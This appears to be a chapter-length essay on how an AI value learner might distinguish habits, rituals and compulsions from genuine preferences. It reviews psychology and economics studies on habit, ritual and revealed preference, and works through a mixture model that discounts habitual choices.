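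A day in the laboratory may involve more repetitions than a commuter makes of the same turn in five years. The one-day group in New York pressed the keys about 1,900 times on average. Under the repetition rule, that many presses of a single key would bring the response to 85% of its full strength, even with a learning rate of 0.001.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that most of these people had no habit and kept pressing because they still wanted the food. Nobody was going to make them eat what they earned, and they could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to get the experiment over with. Others may have pressed because they had nothing else to do. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would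 want one later.

To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues kept the task and replaced the snacks with money. Students in Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. One group trained for one day and the other for three. A message then told them that, because of a crisis, one of the two, such as gold, would cost them money from then on. Students could not put off this loss, whereas they could have saved a chocolate for later.

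Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 clearly cut back on the outcome that now cost them money. Most of the other 36 cut back too, but by less. More practice seemed to make people more flexible, the opposite of what we would expect if practice builds habits. In the three-day group, 77% fell into the more flexible category, compared with 56% of the one-day group. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think people with more training understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

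They had also asked everyone how pleasant they found each outcome after the announcement. People who rated the losing outcome less harshly were more likely to keep pressing for it, and some seem to have misread the message. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, where the people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also changed their behaviour least.

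These correlations are modest (0.32 in the new data, 0.20 in Pool's and about 0.28 in Gera's) and leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Crude ratings on a short scale would weaken any true relationship, but some of the people who kept pressing for snacks may still have had habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also had no group that ate its fill of a snack, so they can't rule out that people simply think harder after a written warning than after eating their fill. They reply that the experiments that found an effect of practice also used explicit instructions.

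They also argue on theoretical grounds that habits save effort in stable conditions, and that an animal that formed them within a day would often get stuck with an action that had worked only briefly. This is reasonable, but it assumes that days matter more than repetitions, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The money experiment is better evidence. If a day of key-pressing had made most people insensitive to what they earned, changing the currency shouldn't have made them sensitive again.

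The sorting method also had a flaw. It classed people by how much their pressing had changed, so some who had pressed very little during training counted as inflexible because their pressing could hardly fall, even though they then never pressed for the losing outcome.

### When pressing the key stops helping

Molinero and colleagues ran the other test from the rat laboratory on university students, who saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once each second. During training, a press brought a reward 60% of the time and doing nothing never did. In the test, a press was still rewarded 60% of the time, but doing nothing now brought a reward 90% of the time. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn 72 rewards on average, compared with 108 for never pressing.

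Over three days, each student practised with one shape for 24 of these blocks and with another for six. If practice creates habits, people should have found it harder to stop pressing for the first shape. In the first experiment, with 50 students, pressing fell from 90% of the available seconds to 38% for the much-practised shape, and from 88% to 36% for the other. A second experiment, with 57 students, also found no effect of practice, though students pressed more in the test, at 62% and 63%.

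The first experiment contained one hint of a habit. In the first test block, students seemed to find it slightly harder to stop pressing for the much-practised shape, though the difference could easily have been chance. Molinero and colleagues therefore registered that comparison in advance and tested it in a third experiment with 147 students, where the difference disappeared.

Many students still pressed when they would have done better not to. After each block, they rated how far their presses caused or prevented the reward, and those who thought pressing still helped pressed most. They were wrong about the task, but pressing was sensible given what they believed.

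An earlier study had counted people as habitual if they kept pressing after the benefit of a press had shrunk but not vanished. Molinero and colleagues object that when a press has no downside, it's worth making as long as it helps at all. Similarly, if a commuter's usual road was ten minutes faster than the alternative and is now two minutes faster, she still has no reason to switch, so an observer can't tell from her staying on it whether she is acting out of habit.

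### Habits that appear when there is no time to think

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did find habits in the laboratory, by limiting people's time to think. Participants learned which of four responses went with each of four symbols, either in one session or over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct responses for two of the symbols and controlled how long people had to prepare each answer.

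When people had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to respond, those with four days of practice gave the old response by mistake more often than those with one session. With more time, the difference vanished and their behaviour looked goal-directed. Luque and colleagues found something similar after three days of practice. Their participants chose correctly when an outcome lost its value, but under time pressure they took longer to do so for well-practised responses. This delay disappeared when they had four seconds to respond.

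This helps explain the earlier failures. Most of those tests let people go at their own pace, and even the fast ones that de Wit and colleagues used allowed about a second. Most also asked people to hold back a response rather than replace it with another. Du and Haith (2025) found that the choice of which response to make becomes habitual more readily than the decision whether to respond. A driver at a junction is choosing which response to make, because she has to turn one way or the other.

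Time pressure doesn't always reveal an effect of practice. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) had people play a skateboarder who collects ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Players had a little over half a second to decide whether to press the space bar for each vehicle. Some ice creams earned points and others lost them, and the values later changed. People found it harder to leave an ice cream that used to be valuable than one that had never been, which suggests that seeing the vehicle had begun to trigger a press. With more practice, people said their responses felt more automatic, but they became no less flexible. In the longer of the two experiments, though, those who reported the most automatic responses made more slips.

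The commuter has enough time in Hardwick's sense, since she sees a junction many seconds before she reaches it, but she can use that time only if she is thinking about the road. Watson and colleagues give the example of someone who sets out for a new office but turns left at the crossroads towards the old one. She would have given the correct direction if asked a moment before.

Tiredness may have a similar effect, though apparently a small one. In *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024) asked 105 adults several times a day how sleepy they were and how automatic their current activity was. People reported acting more automatically when they were sleepier than usual, but sleepiness accounted for only about 2% of the variation. People who were generally sleepier than others were no more habitual.

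### Popcorn, snacks and ordinary days

Habits formed in the laboratory are at most a few weeks old, and most are a few days old. Neal and colleagues (2011) studied a habit that people already had, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave people fresh or stale popcorn in a cinema or a meeting room. De Wit and colleagues report that people with a strong habit ate more of the stale popcorn than others did in the cinema, but not in the meeting room.

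This is close to a devaluation test outside the laboratory, because staleness lowers the worth of the popcorn. The regular popcorn eaters didn't eat more stale popcorn than others in the meeting room, as they should have if they were simply less fussy. The surroundings seem to have mattered, as they would if the sight of a screen and a row of seats sets off the eating. However, the researchers relied on people's reports of their habits instead of creating the habits themselves, and regular popcorn eaters may differ from other cinemagoers in other ways. They might, for instance, value having something to eat during a film.

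Evidence about habit in ordinary life comes only from people's reports of what they were doing and how it felt. Rebar and colleagues' study, described earlier, found that habit prompted 65% of behaviours, and it also compared habit with intention. According to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), 46% of behaviours were both habitual and intended. *Life on autopilot* (2025), a news report on the same study, gives 17% for habitual behaviours that did not match the person's intentions. Nearly three-quarters of habitual behaviour was therefore intended. The 17% of behaviours that were habitual but did not match intentions are the most misleading for a value learner, and there are enough of them to matter.

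These percentages don't measure how much behaviour would fail a flexibility test. Participants rated how far they had started doing something automatically or without thinking, but an action that starts that way can still stop as soon as it becomes pointless. Watson's players felt that their actions became more automatic with practice, but they did not become more rigid. Someone who puts the kettle on each morning without thinking will probably not try more than once during a power cut.

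People may also be poor judges of their own habits. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) reports an online experiment on helping, with 809 adults, and a study of coffee drinking among 112 students. Habit predicted what people did at least as well as their moods and other inner states did, but people tended to overlook it when they explained their behaviour. Rebar's figure for intended behaviour may therefore be too high.

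### Two errors in testing people

An observer using the flexibility test can mistake goal-directed action for habit. This happens when the experimenter thinks an outcome has lost its value but the person doesn't, as with the smokers, or when the person hasn't realised that her action has stopped working, as with some of Molinero's students. To avoid this mistake, a value learner has to check each person separately rather than rely on averages. In the snack experiments, pleasantness ratings fell for the group as a whole but not for everyone in it.

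The test can also miss a habit if the person thinks hard enough to suppress it. Hardwick's participants failed only when they had too little time to prepare, so a researcher who had used only the slow version would have reported no habit. People may also suppress snacking habits at home. *Do habits always override intentions?* found that people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks, while people who meant to avoid snacks ate fewer. Some participants seem to have had both the habit and the intention, and may have held back on some occasions and given in on others. The study counted snacks over two weeks, so it can't show when they held back.

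Being tested may make people deliberate. If a researcher tells the commuter about the shortcut, sits beside her and asks which way she'd like to go, she will probably take the shortcut. Three weeks later, thinking about a meeting, she may take the old lane before she notices. The drive with the researcher is better evidence of which road she prefers, while the later drive is a better guide to what she'll do on most mornings. A value learner that has seen only one of these drives could easily mistake evidence of her habits for evidence of her preferences, or the reverse.

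## Rituals, rules and promises: when the act itself is wanted

Some people carry on as before even when they have plenty of time to think and know what has changed. A Jewish woman lights candles before sunset every Friday to welcome the Sabbath. Her great-grandmother also needed the candles to see by, but the woman still lights them now that she has electricity. Her Muslim neighbour doesn't eat pork, and wouldn't start even if a vet assured him the meat was safe. A friend promised to read to a blind man every Sunday, and she still goes even though somebody has offered her paid work at that hour.

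One person wants to perform a rite, another to obey a dietary law and a third to keep a promise. An observer who changes only the lighting, the safety of the meat or the pay will record that all three fail to adapt. It would be a mistake to conclude that they have no goal, because the observer's model leaves out the goals they do have.

### How people recognise a ritual

*Ritual morphospace revisited* defines ritual as social action with a fixed, formal and repetitive sequence, a shared meaning, and some steps that serve no practical purpose. According to *Religion and Morality*, nobody could explain in physical terms, even in principle, how the steps of a ritual bring about its stated goal. When asked why they perform the steps, participants often cite tradition or refer the anthropologist to someone older.

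The movements alone may not show that an act is a ritual. Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013) point out in *Stick to the script* that someone might light a candle to find a lost object in the dark or to mourn a death. To test which cues children use to tell the difference, they showed 259 children aged three to six a video of someone pushing pegs up and down on a board and tapping with a mallet. Some children first heard "She always does it this way", and others heard "She gets pegs up". Each child then had a minute with the board, without being told to copy, and scored a point for each of six details they reproduced.

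Children who had heard that she always did it this way copied 3.7 details on average, and the others copied 3.1. The number of people in the video mattered more. Children copied 2.5 details after watching one woman do the sequence twice, 3.2 after two people did it one after the other, and 3.9 after two people did it once in unison. Herrmann and colleagues think that children take unison as a sign that a convention governs the exact form. Some children explained their copying with reasons such as "Because I have to do what she does".

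Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival explanation for this sort of copying, which is that children may wrongly assume that every deliberate step helps to produce the result. This can't fully explain the copying here, because how much children copied the same steps depended on what the experimenter had said. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip any step they can see is irrelevant and go straight for the reward, while human children and adults still perform it. On a simple flexibility test, the apes would look more goal-directed than humans.

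Adults also treat apparently pointless movements as goals. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed people a cartoon character who jumped, slid to one side, came back, jumped and slid to the other. In one version, the movements put coloured balls into boxes of matching colours, and all 26 people who saw it said he meant to sort the balls. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he simply meant to make those movements, and about a third imagined a goal beyond the movements, such as jumping over a fence.

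People's predictions matched their answers. Among those who named only the movements as the goal, 36 of 43 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Those who had imagined an outside goal were split about evenly. In a second experiment, 30 viewers saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path, and none of them thought the movements were his goal.

In a third experiment, Tim carried a star towards a box with a star on it. Nobody named the movements as the goal when he only approached the box, but 10 out of 30 people did when he then went back. More trips back and forth raised this only to 12 and 13, which could easily be chance. Repetition therefore mattered much less than whether the route made sense as a way to reach something.

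It is less certain that a ritual makes the things used in it seem more valuable. In *Adopting the ritual stance*, Kapitány and Nielsen (2015) showed 474 adults videos of a man preparing drinks. In some of the ritual videos, he waved a cloth near a glass without touching it, while in the matching ordinary videos he wiped the glass. Viewers didn't think the ritual had physically changed anything, but they rated the drinks as more special and more desirable. In *Ritualized Objects* (2019), a later study with predictions registered in advance, the same researchers found that ritual actions alone were not enough to produce this effect, although viewers remembered those actions in more detail than ordinary ones.

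### Values that people refuse to trade

Offering someone money to break a rule is a poor way to measure how much she cares about it when the rule involves what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls sacred values, which a community refuses to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. In a study published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Among people who considered the disputed issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased support for violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced that support. A value learner that assumed everything had a price would have predicted that adding money would make the deal more acceptable.

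Suppose the neighbour refuses £100 to eat a bacon sandwich, then £1,000, then £10,000. If a value learner represents his law as one more term in a reward function, it has to raise the value of keeping the law after every refusal. It could instead treat the law as a constraint that removes some options before he compares the rest. But a strict constraint implies that he would give up anything to avoid the smallest risk of eating pork, and he eats in restaurants where the cook might make a mistake. Islamic law would also let him eat pork if he were starving. So he is willing to weigh the law against some things, but not against money.

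People can also get angry when others change a ritual. *When alterations are violations* (Stein, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 4,213 participants in which even minor changes to group rituals provoked moral outrage and punishment. Fraternity members who missed the more ritualistic parts of an initiation provoked more outrage than those who missed other parts. The researchers attribute this to group rituals representing the group's sacred values. These results need independent replication. The paper has a page on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers state where the data in their joint papers came from and why they have or haven't retracted those papers.

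If the finding holds, people who don't care about a ritual still have a good reason to perform it unchanged, and a value learner could mistake their wish to avoid trouble for devotion. The finding also affects how people should change a ritual. During the pandemic, Medical Xpress (2020) quoted Schroeder's advice that families alter holiday rituals in ways that still celebrate the group's values. That advice assumes that the exact form matters less than what it stands for, which will be true of some families and some rituals.

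### Changing what counts as proper

We can repair the flexibility test by adding the missing goal to the model. Let R be 1 if the woman has performed the rite properly and 0 if she hasn't. R depends on what she does and on a rule about what counts as proper. The observer changes the rule without changing the practical effects of the act. If she wants R to be 1, she will adapt what she does to the new rule. If the sight of the table on a Friday evening simply triggers the lighting, she will do what she did last week.

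For the Sabbath candles, this change happens every week, because the time of sunset shifts. In London, the sun sets at about twenty past nine in late June and before four in December, so the latest time for lighting moves by more than five hours. A woman who follows that time through the year, and looks it up when she travels, is adapting to the rule. Someone who lights candles at seven whatever the season is more likely to be acting out of habit. The same approach works for the dietary law and the promise.

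| Behaviour | Change that makes no difference | Change in what the rule requires | Response of someone who cares about the rule | Response of someone acting only from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting Sabbath candles | The house gets electric light | Sunset comes earlier | Lights them earlier | Lights them at the usual time |
| Avoiding pork | A vet certifies the meat as safe | A favourite sweet turns out to contain pork gelatine | Gives up the sweet | Keeps eating the sweet |
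| Reading to a friend on Sundays | Someone offers paid work at that hour | The friend releases her from the promise | Feels free to take the work | Turns up anyway |

After her friend releases her from the promise, the reader might keep visiting because she enjoys his company. The observer would then have to find out whether she goes when he is away.

A theory of ritual by the anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw helps explain why the repair should work. According to an essay from the Theopolis Institute, the theory holds that people who perform a ritual choose to take part but accept that they did not devise its acts. The woman has chosen to keep the Sabbath, and her tradition determines what that involves. Her intention therefore shows in how she responds to the tradition, and an observer who only varies how useful candles are will not see it.

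Adapting to a rite's rule doesn't show that a believer values the rite for its own sake. She may do it to please her family. If she still looks up the time of sunset when she is alone in a hotel, their approval can't be the whole reason. Effects that only the believer expects are harder to rule out as motives. One Brazilian charm against a partner's infidelity is to throw a white handkerchief into a running river. A woman who uses it would presumably change the colour if an expert told her to, so she would pass the repaired test, but what she wants is a faithful partner. A value learner that protected her access to rivers would have inferred the wrong goal. An experimenter can't remove God's favour to see whether a believer continues without it, but can ask her what she thinks the rite is for.

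A failure is ambiguous too, because the person may not accept the new rule. When the Catholic Church began to celebrate Mass in local languages in the 1960s, some Catholics kept to the Latin form. Many of them knew exactly what had changed and thought the old form was right. The observer therefore has to change what the person considers proper, and an official announcement may not do that. Someone who argues about who has the authority to alter the rite clearly cares how people perform it.

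### Compulsions

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) also repeat set actions, such as washing or checking, but they generally recognise them as excessive and want to stop. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues tested whether these patients misjudge what their actions achieve, or know what they achieve and act anyway (*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, 2019).

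They compared 27 patients with 27 people without the disorder, using the task that Molinero and colleagues later adapted for their students. Each reward was worth 25p, and the chances of getting one by pressing and by not pressing varied over twelve blocks. Participants rated the effect of pressing from −100 (it always prevented the reward) to 100 (it always caused it). The most informative comparison is between a block in which pressing earned a reward 60% of the time and doing nothing never did, and a block in which doing nothing earned one 30% of the time.

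| | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds with a press, no free rewards | 62% | 56% |
| Seconds with a press, free rewards 30% of the time | 38% | 53% |
| Rated effect of pressing, no free rewards | 56 | 54 |
| Rated effect of pressing, free rewards 30% of the time | 22 | 33 |

Both groups noticed that pressing now made less difference, and their ratings did not reliably differ across the whole experiment. But the patients hardly reduced their pressing. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that the patients' actions no longer matched what they knew, and that a tendency towards habit may be central to the disorder.

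This comparison is flawed because pressing still doubled the chance of a reward and had no downside. At these rates, patients would have earned about 55 rewards in the second block and controls about 50. It made sense to keep pressing, which is Molinero and colleagues' point about presses with no downside. When pressing reduced the chance of a reward, patients pressed no more than controls did.

The blocks in which pressing made no difference are better evidence. Of the 22 patients who recognised this and described what they had done, 10 said they had kept pressing, compared with 1 of 27 controls. Three patients mentioned checking whether anything had changed, three pressed just in case the rewards stopped, and only two attributed it to habit. Checking is sensible when the experimenter keeps changing the odds, though patients seem to have felt more need to do it. The measure of habit was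 also unrelated to the severity of their symptoms, which is surprising if habit drives the disorder, although 27 people are too few to settle this. Patients' knowledge is also not always intact. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* describes an earlier experiment in which patients kept responding for outcomes that had lost their value, but also knew less about which action led to which outcome.

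It is unclear whether a compulsion expresses a want. A man who washes his hands for an hour probably wants relief from the fear of contamination, and washing may bring some, so in that sense his behaviour has a goal. But he may also want to be rid of both the fear and the washing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that such desires about our own desires help to show which desires we identify with. If the man seeks treatment, a value learner should give that more weight than how often he washes, and should help him to stop rather than make washing easier.

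The repaired test can sometimes separate a compulsion from a rite. Suppose two people repeat a prayer, and a priest whose authority they both accept tells them that saying it once is enough. If the first stops and the second agrees with the priest but still can't stop, a wish to pray properly doesn't explain the second person's repetition. But many compulsions have private rules, such as washing until it feels right, and someone who follows such a rule may adjust his behaviour precisely to meet it. The observer then needs to know whether he would keep the rule if he could choose. The woman with the candles would probably refuse a pill that removed her wish to light them, while the man might welcome one that removed his need to wash.

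### Crediting too many routines

Once a value learner's model includes the possibility that people want an act for itself, it can explain any routine that way, including the commuter's. Schachner and Carey explain why people don't usually draw this conclusion. The general idea that someone wants a movement for itself doesn't predict any particular movement, and so many patterns of movement are possible that each is unlikely beforehand to be the goal.

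Suppose an observer thinks Tim is equally likely to want to sort the balls or to move in some pattern, and divides the second possibility evenly among 1,000 patterns. If someone sorting the balls would make the observed movements half the time, the odds favour sorting by 500 to 1. If there were no balls, and the best remaining outside goal would produce those movements once in 100,000 times, the odds would favour the movement goal by 100 to 1.

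This calculation leaves out habit, which predicts the commuter's morning route as well as a fondness for the old road does. People also have quirks that serve no goal. Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, found that observers quickly learn how a particular person tends to move and discount it when they infer her goal. A value learner could do the same with someone who always takes the stairs two at a time.

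Before concluding that a person values a routine for its own sake, a value learner should look for signs that she has a standard for doing it properly, such as correcting her mistakes. A pilgrim whose bus carries him past a shrine where he meant to pray will probably walk back to it, whereas the commuter is unlikely to turn round and drive a stretch of the old road that she missed because of a diversion.

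## Discounting habits as evidence of what people want

The commuter probably doesn't value the old road for its own sake, and on the discounting reading, her morning drives along it were never much evidence that she did. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. If she would turn left at the junction whatever she wanted, the turn is equally likely under every hypothesis about her wants, so even a hundred such turns are not evidence for any of them.

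Taking behaviour at face value is sometimes plainly wrong. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A value learner that assumed the children were choosing what they wanted would infer that they prefer two treats to five.

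### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot whose behaviour is entirely rigid. It moves forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at whatever appears blue enough. Although anyone watching would say it was trying to rid the world of blue objects, it fires at a blue hologram every time and ignores the grey projector casting it. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms makes no difference, because the firing program never uses its output.

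Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal belonged to whoever commissioned the robot, much as Kenton and colleagues traced a thermostat's goal to its designers. One commenter on the essay objected that people differ from the robot because we can ask them what they want and don't have to rely on what they do out of habit. The commuter could say she would rather save the five minutes, and on some mornings she does take the shortcut.

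In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, suggested that people might have a "hidden utility function" underneath their automatic behaviour. He drew on a neuroscientific theory that three brain systems supply the values that determine our choices. One plans ahead using a model of the world, another relies on cached values, and the third produces built-in reactions, such as a chick's running towards food. Muehlhauser thought that on reflection we might disown the last two and regard only the planning system's preferences as our own. A value learner would then have to infer those preferences and ignore the rest. He was tentative about this, acknowledging that nobody knew how the three systems interact or whether the planning system has coherent preferences.

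### Allowing for both habit and choice

A value learner doesn't have to decide that everything the commuter does is habit. It can use a mixture model, in which she acts from habit with probability w each morning and otherwise follows the standard choice rule. Her habit always puts her on the old route, so:

P(old route) = w + (1 − w) × P(old route under the choice rule)

P(shortcut) = (1 − w) × P(shortcut under the choice rule)

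Suppose the value learner is comparing two hypotheses. Either she prefers the old route by the equivalent of five minutes, all things considered, or she prefers the shortcut by the same amount. With β at 0.2 per minute, the choice rule puts her on the route she prefers 73% of the time and on the other 27% of the time. If habit played no part, one morning on the old route would multiply the odds that she prefers it by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.72. If w is 0.8, the probabilities are:

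| What she does | If she prefers the old route | If she prefers the shortcut | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the old route | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.946 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.854 | 1.11 times towards the old route |
| Takes the shortcut | 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 | 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146 | 2.72 times towards the shortcut |

A morning on the old route now gives the value learner very little information, because she would probably have taken it anyway. A morning on the shortcut is as informative as it would be if she had no habits. In this model she takes the shortcut only when she chooses to, so the factor of 0.2 appears in both probabilities and cancels out. It takes about ten mornings on the old route to offset one on the shortcut.

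Discounting habit can reverse a conclusion. Suppose she takes the old route from Monday to Thursday and the shortcut on Friday. A value learner that starts from even odds and ignores habit will put the odds at about 20 to 1 that she prefers the old route. With w at 0.8, the same week gives odds of about 1.8 to 1 that she prefers the shortcut.

Friday gets this much weight only because the model allows no other reason for taking the shortcut. The police might have closed the old road, or she might have had a parcel to drop off. If each morning there is a 5% chance that such an event sends her down the shortcut regardless of her preference, Friday's factor falls from 2.72 to 1.87. Departures from a strong habit are rare, so even a few accidents can make up a large share of them. A value learner that relies on departures should check what caused them.

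### Removing suspect choices

Economists have a version of the discounting reading that doesn't need a probability of habit. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge people's welfare from their choices even when those choices conflict. They separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner acting for her would ignore. The order of the options is one example, and which option is the default is another. One option then ranks above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

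Suppose the commuter takes the old road when she is thinking about work, but picks the shortcut when her husband asks her at breakfast which way she wants to go. Neither road ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when both were available. Bernheim and Rangel accept such ambiguity but suggest a way to reduce it. The analyst can discard a choice if there is evidence that the person was mistaken about her options when she made it. She may have noticed only some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what would follow. If the shortcut never crosses the commuter's mind when she is thinking about work, the analyst can discard the choices she makes then. Only the breakfast choice is left, so the shortcut ranks higher.

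The evidence for deleting a choice has to come from something other than the choice itself. In one of their examples, a man chooses one option when he hears both described and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should go by the choice he made after hearing the descriptions. They also mention American visitors to Britain, who are often hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. We don't take this as evidence that the visitors want to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, the two economists argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. They would therefore disregard choices made near such cues and go by others, such as arrangements an addict makes in advance to avoid the drug.

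They call a choice a mistake if someone makes it in a suspect situation and that person's choices in other situations contradict it. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make a choice a mistake. If the commuter takes the old road when she is distracted and also picks it at breakfast, her two choices agree, so her habit doesn't count as a mistake.

Deletion is cruder than the mixture model because it treats a busy morning as if w were 1 and the breakfast choice as if w were 0, though she may be half attending on both occasions. However, the analyst has to name each situation they delete and give a reason, so other people can challenge the decision. When a deletion is disputed, Bernheim and Rangel recommend restoring the choice and checking whether the conclusion changes. For people whose choices are suspect in nearly every situation, such as someone with severe dementia, they suggest using the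 choices of similar people who are not impaired. For a commuter who never drives attentively, a value learner might look at what her neighbours do.

### How people judge each other's habits

People often have to work out what somebody meant by an action that might have been a habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people allow for habit when they do this. In the first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and predicted how a man would travel between work and home. Some saw him take the shortest available road twice, and others saw him take it eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips expected him to use it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight.

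The researchers then told everyone that he had stuck to the old road, and asked why. Habit, routine or something similar came up in 43% of explanations after two trips and 57% after eight. This count was generous, since it included words such as "always" and "familiar", which could also describe a man who likes the road he knows. Even so, many people who hadn't predicted a habit accepted one as an explanation afterwards.

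In two further experiments, people imagined that the man had made the trip up to 100 times. When the question mentioned that he might have formed a habit, people thought he was more likely to miss the shortcut the more often he had driven the old road, though their estimates levelled off at about 50%. When it didn't mention habit, the number of trips made no reliable difference. People may therefore underestimate how much habit affects the routes drivers take. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

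People thought of habit much more readily when the story was about door knobs. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. In one version, the knobs in his home turn clockwise, and in the other they turn anticlockwise. People rated which way he would turn the office knob on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 in the first version and 41 in the second, where people thought he would probably turn it the wrong way out of habit, despite the warning.

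Another 41 people read that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. They chose among three explanations:

| Why he turned it the wrong way | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to it | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

A separate group rated how much he was to blame from 0 to 100, averaging 68.6 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 47.5 if they turned anticlockwise. The same action was weaker evidence of malice when he had a habit that would explain it, as it would be in the mixture model. The blame ratings support this less directly than the explanations do, because people may also blame a man less for an error that was hard to prevent. In a follow-up, people who attributed the error to habit blamed him less than those who called it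 an accident, though neither group thought he meant any harm.

People also seem to vary something like w to fit the situation. When the man's knobs at home turned anticlockwise, people's average prediction was 33 if he was late and grabbed the knob at once, but 64 if he hesitated first. They also expected more errors when he was preoccupied with a meeting. In laboratory experiments, habits tend to show up when people are hurried or preoccupied, so the observers at least adjusted their judgements in the right direction. A value learner could learn from people how to recognise an absent-minded act, but it shouldn't copy their estimates of how often such acts happen.

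### Choosing the probability of habit

The factor of 1.11 depended on setting w to 0.8, and the commuter's ordinary mornings can't confirm that figure. For any value of w up to nearly 0.77, some preference makes the mixture model reproduce her 77% exactly:

| Probability of habit (w) | Old route's share when she chooses | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | Old route by 6.0 minutes |
| 0.5 | 54% | Old route by 0.8 minutes |
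| 0.6 | 43% | Shortcut by 1.5 minutes |
| 0.685 | 27% | Shortcut by 5.0 minutes |
| 0.75 | 8% | Shortcut by 12.2 minutes |

The top row is the answer the standard rule gave in the first section. In the fourth row, she cares only about driving time, and habit explains the rest. The 0.8 in the earlier example is too high for this commuter, because habit alone would then put her on the old route more often than she takes it. The inferred preference switches from one road to the other when w is about 0.54. Changing β could only make her apparent liking for the old route larger or smaller, whereas changing w can turn it into a dislike. An analyst who was sure that everyone wants to save time could therefore pick a w that made the commuter appear to want that too.

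To avoid this, the value learner needs evidence about w other than which road she took. It could ask whether she remembers deciding, or note whether she was on the phone. A quick choice is ambiguous evidence, because habitual responses tend to be fast, but Gershman and colleagues point out that people also decide quickly when they are confident. If she turns left without a pause, she may not have thought about it, or she may strongly prefer that road. Distraction is ambiguous too, since a driver with a lot on her mind might sensibly prefer a road that needs less attention.

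If this evidence isn't enough to determine w, the value learner should keep a range of possible values for w and check whether its conclusion holds across them. For the commuter, a range from 0.6 to 0.75 would let it conclude that she prefers the shortcut, but not by how much. With a range from 0.4 to 0.7, it couldn't tell which route she prefers. The value learner should also estimate w separately for each person and type of activity, or it will give some people's choices the wrong weight.

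### Care and trained kindness

A rule that discounts habit will also discount routines that matter a lot to people. For example, a father might pack his daughter's lunch every morning while half asleep. Gershman and colleagues mention people who, with little thought, give up their seat to someone who needs it more. Many of them had to practise before it came so easily, and it would be odd to count their kindness for less because the practice worked.

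The mixture model, though, gives one lapse far more weight than one repetition of the habit. Suppose the father packs lunch from habit with probability 0.95, and we compare the hypothesis that he cares about it with the hypothesis that he would rather not bother, using the same 73% and 27% as before. Each packed lunch multiplies the odds that he cares by only 1.02. One missed lunch divides them by 2.72, enough to cancel 42 mornings of packing, even though he may have missed it only because he overslept.

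A defender of the discounting reading can reply that weak evidence for caring isn't evidence of indifference. The lunches barely change the value learner's estimate of how much the father cares, but it can look for other evidence. If the bread has run out and he walks to the shop at six in the morning, that errand is outside his routine and counts fully as evidence that he cares. He can also say what the lunches mean to him. This reply works if the value learner goes on to collect such evidence and leaves his routine alone in the meantime. A system that reorganised his mornings because it had no strong evidence that he cared about lunch would be treating its uncertainty as evidence that he didn't care.

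Muehlhauser's version, which discards the automatic systems altogether, faces a further objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, warned him that love and friendship might be in the systems he wanted to throw away. Sotala's theory gives a reason to take this warning seriously. He suggests that our values are concepts that we have come to associate with past rewards and that then carry a good or bad feeling of their own. We may continue to value something after the original reward has gone. If so, the planning system may get many of its goals from feelings shaped by past reward, and a value learner that removed everything reward had taught us could leave the planner with few goals.

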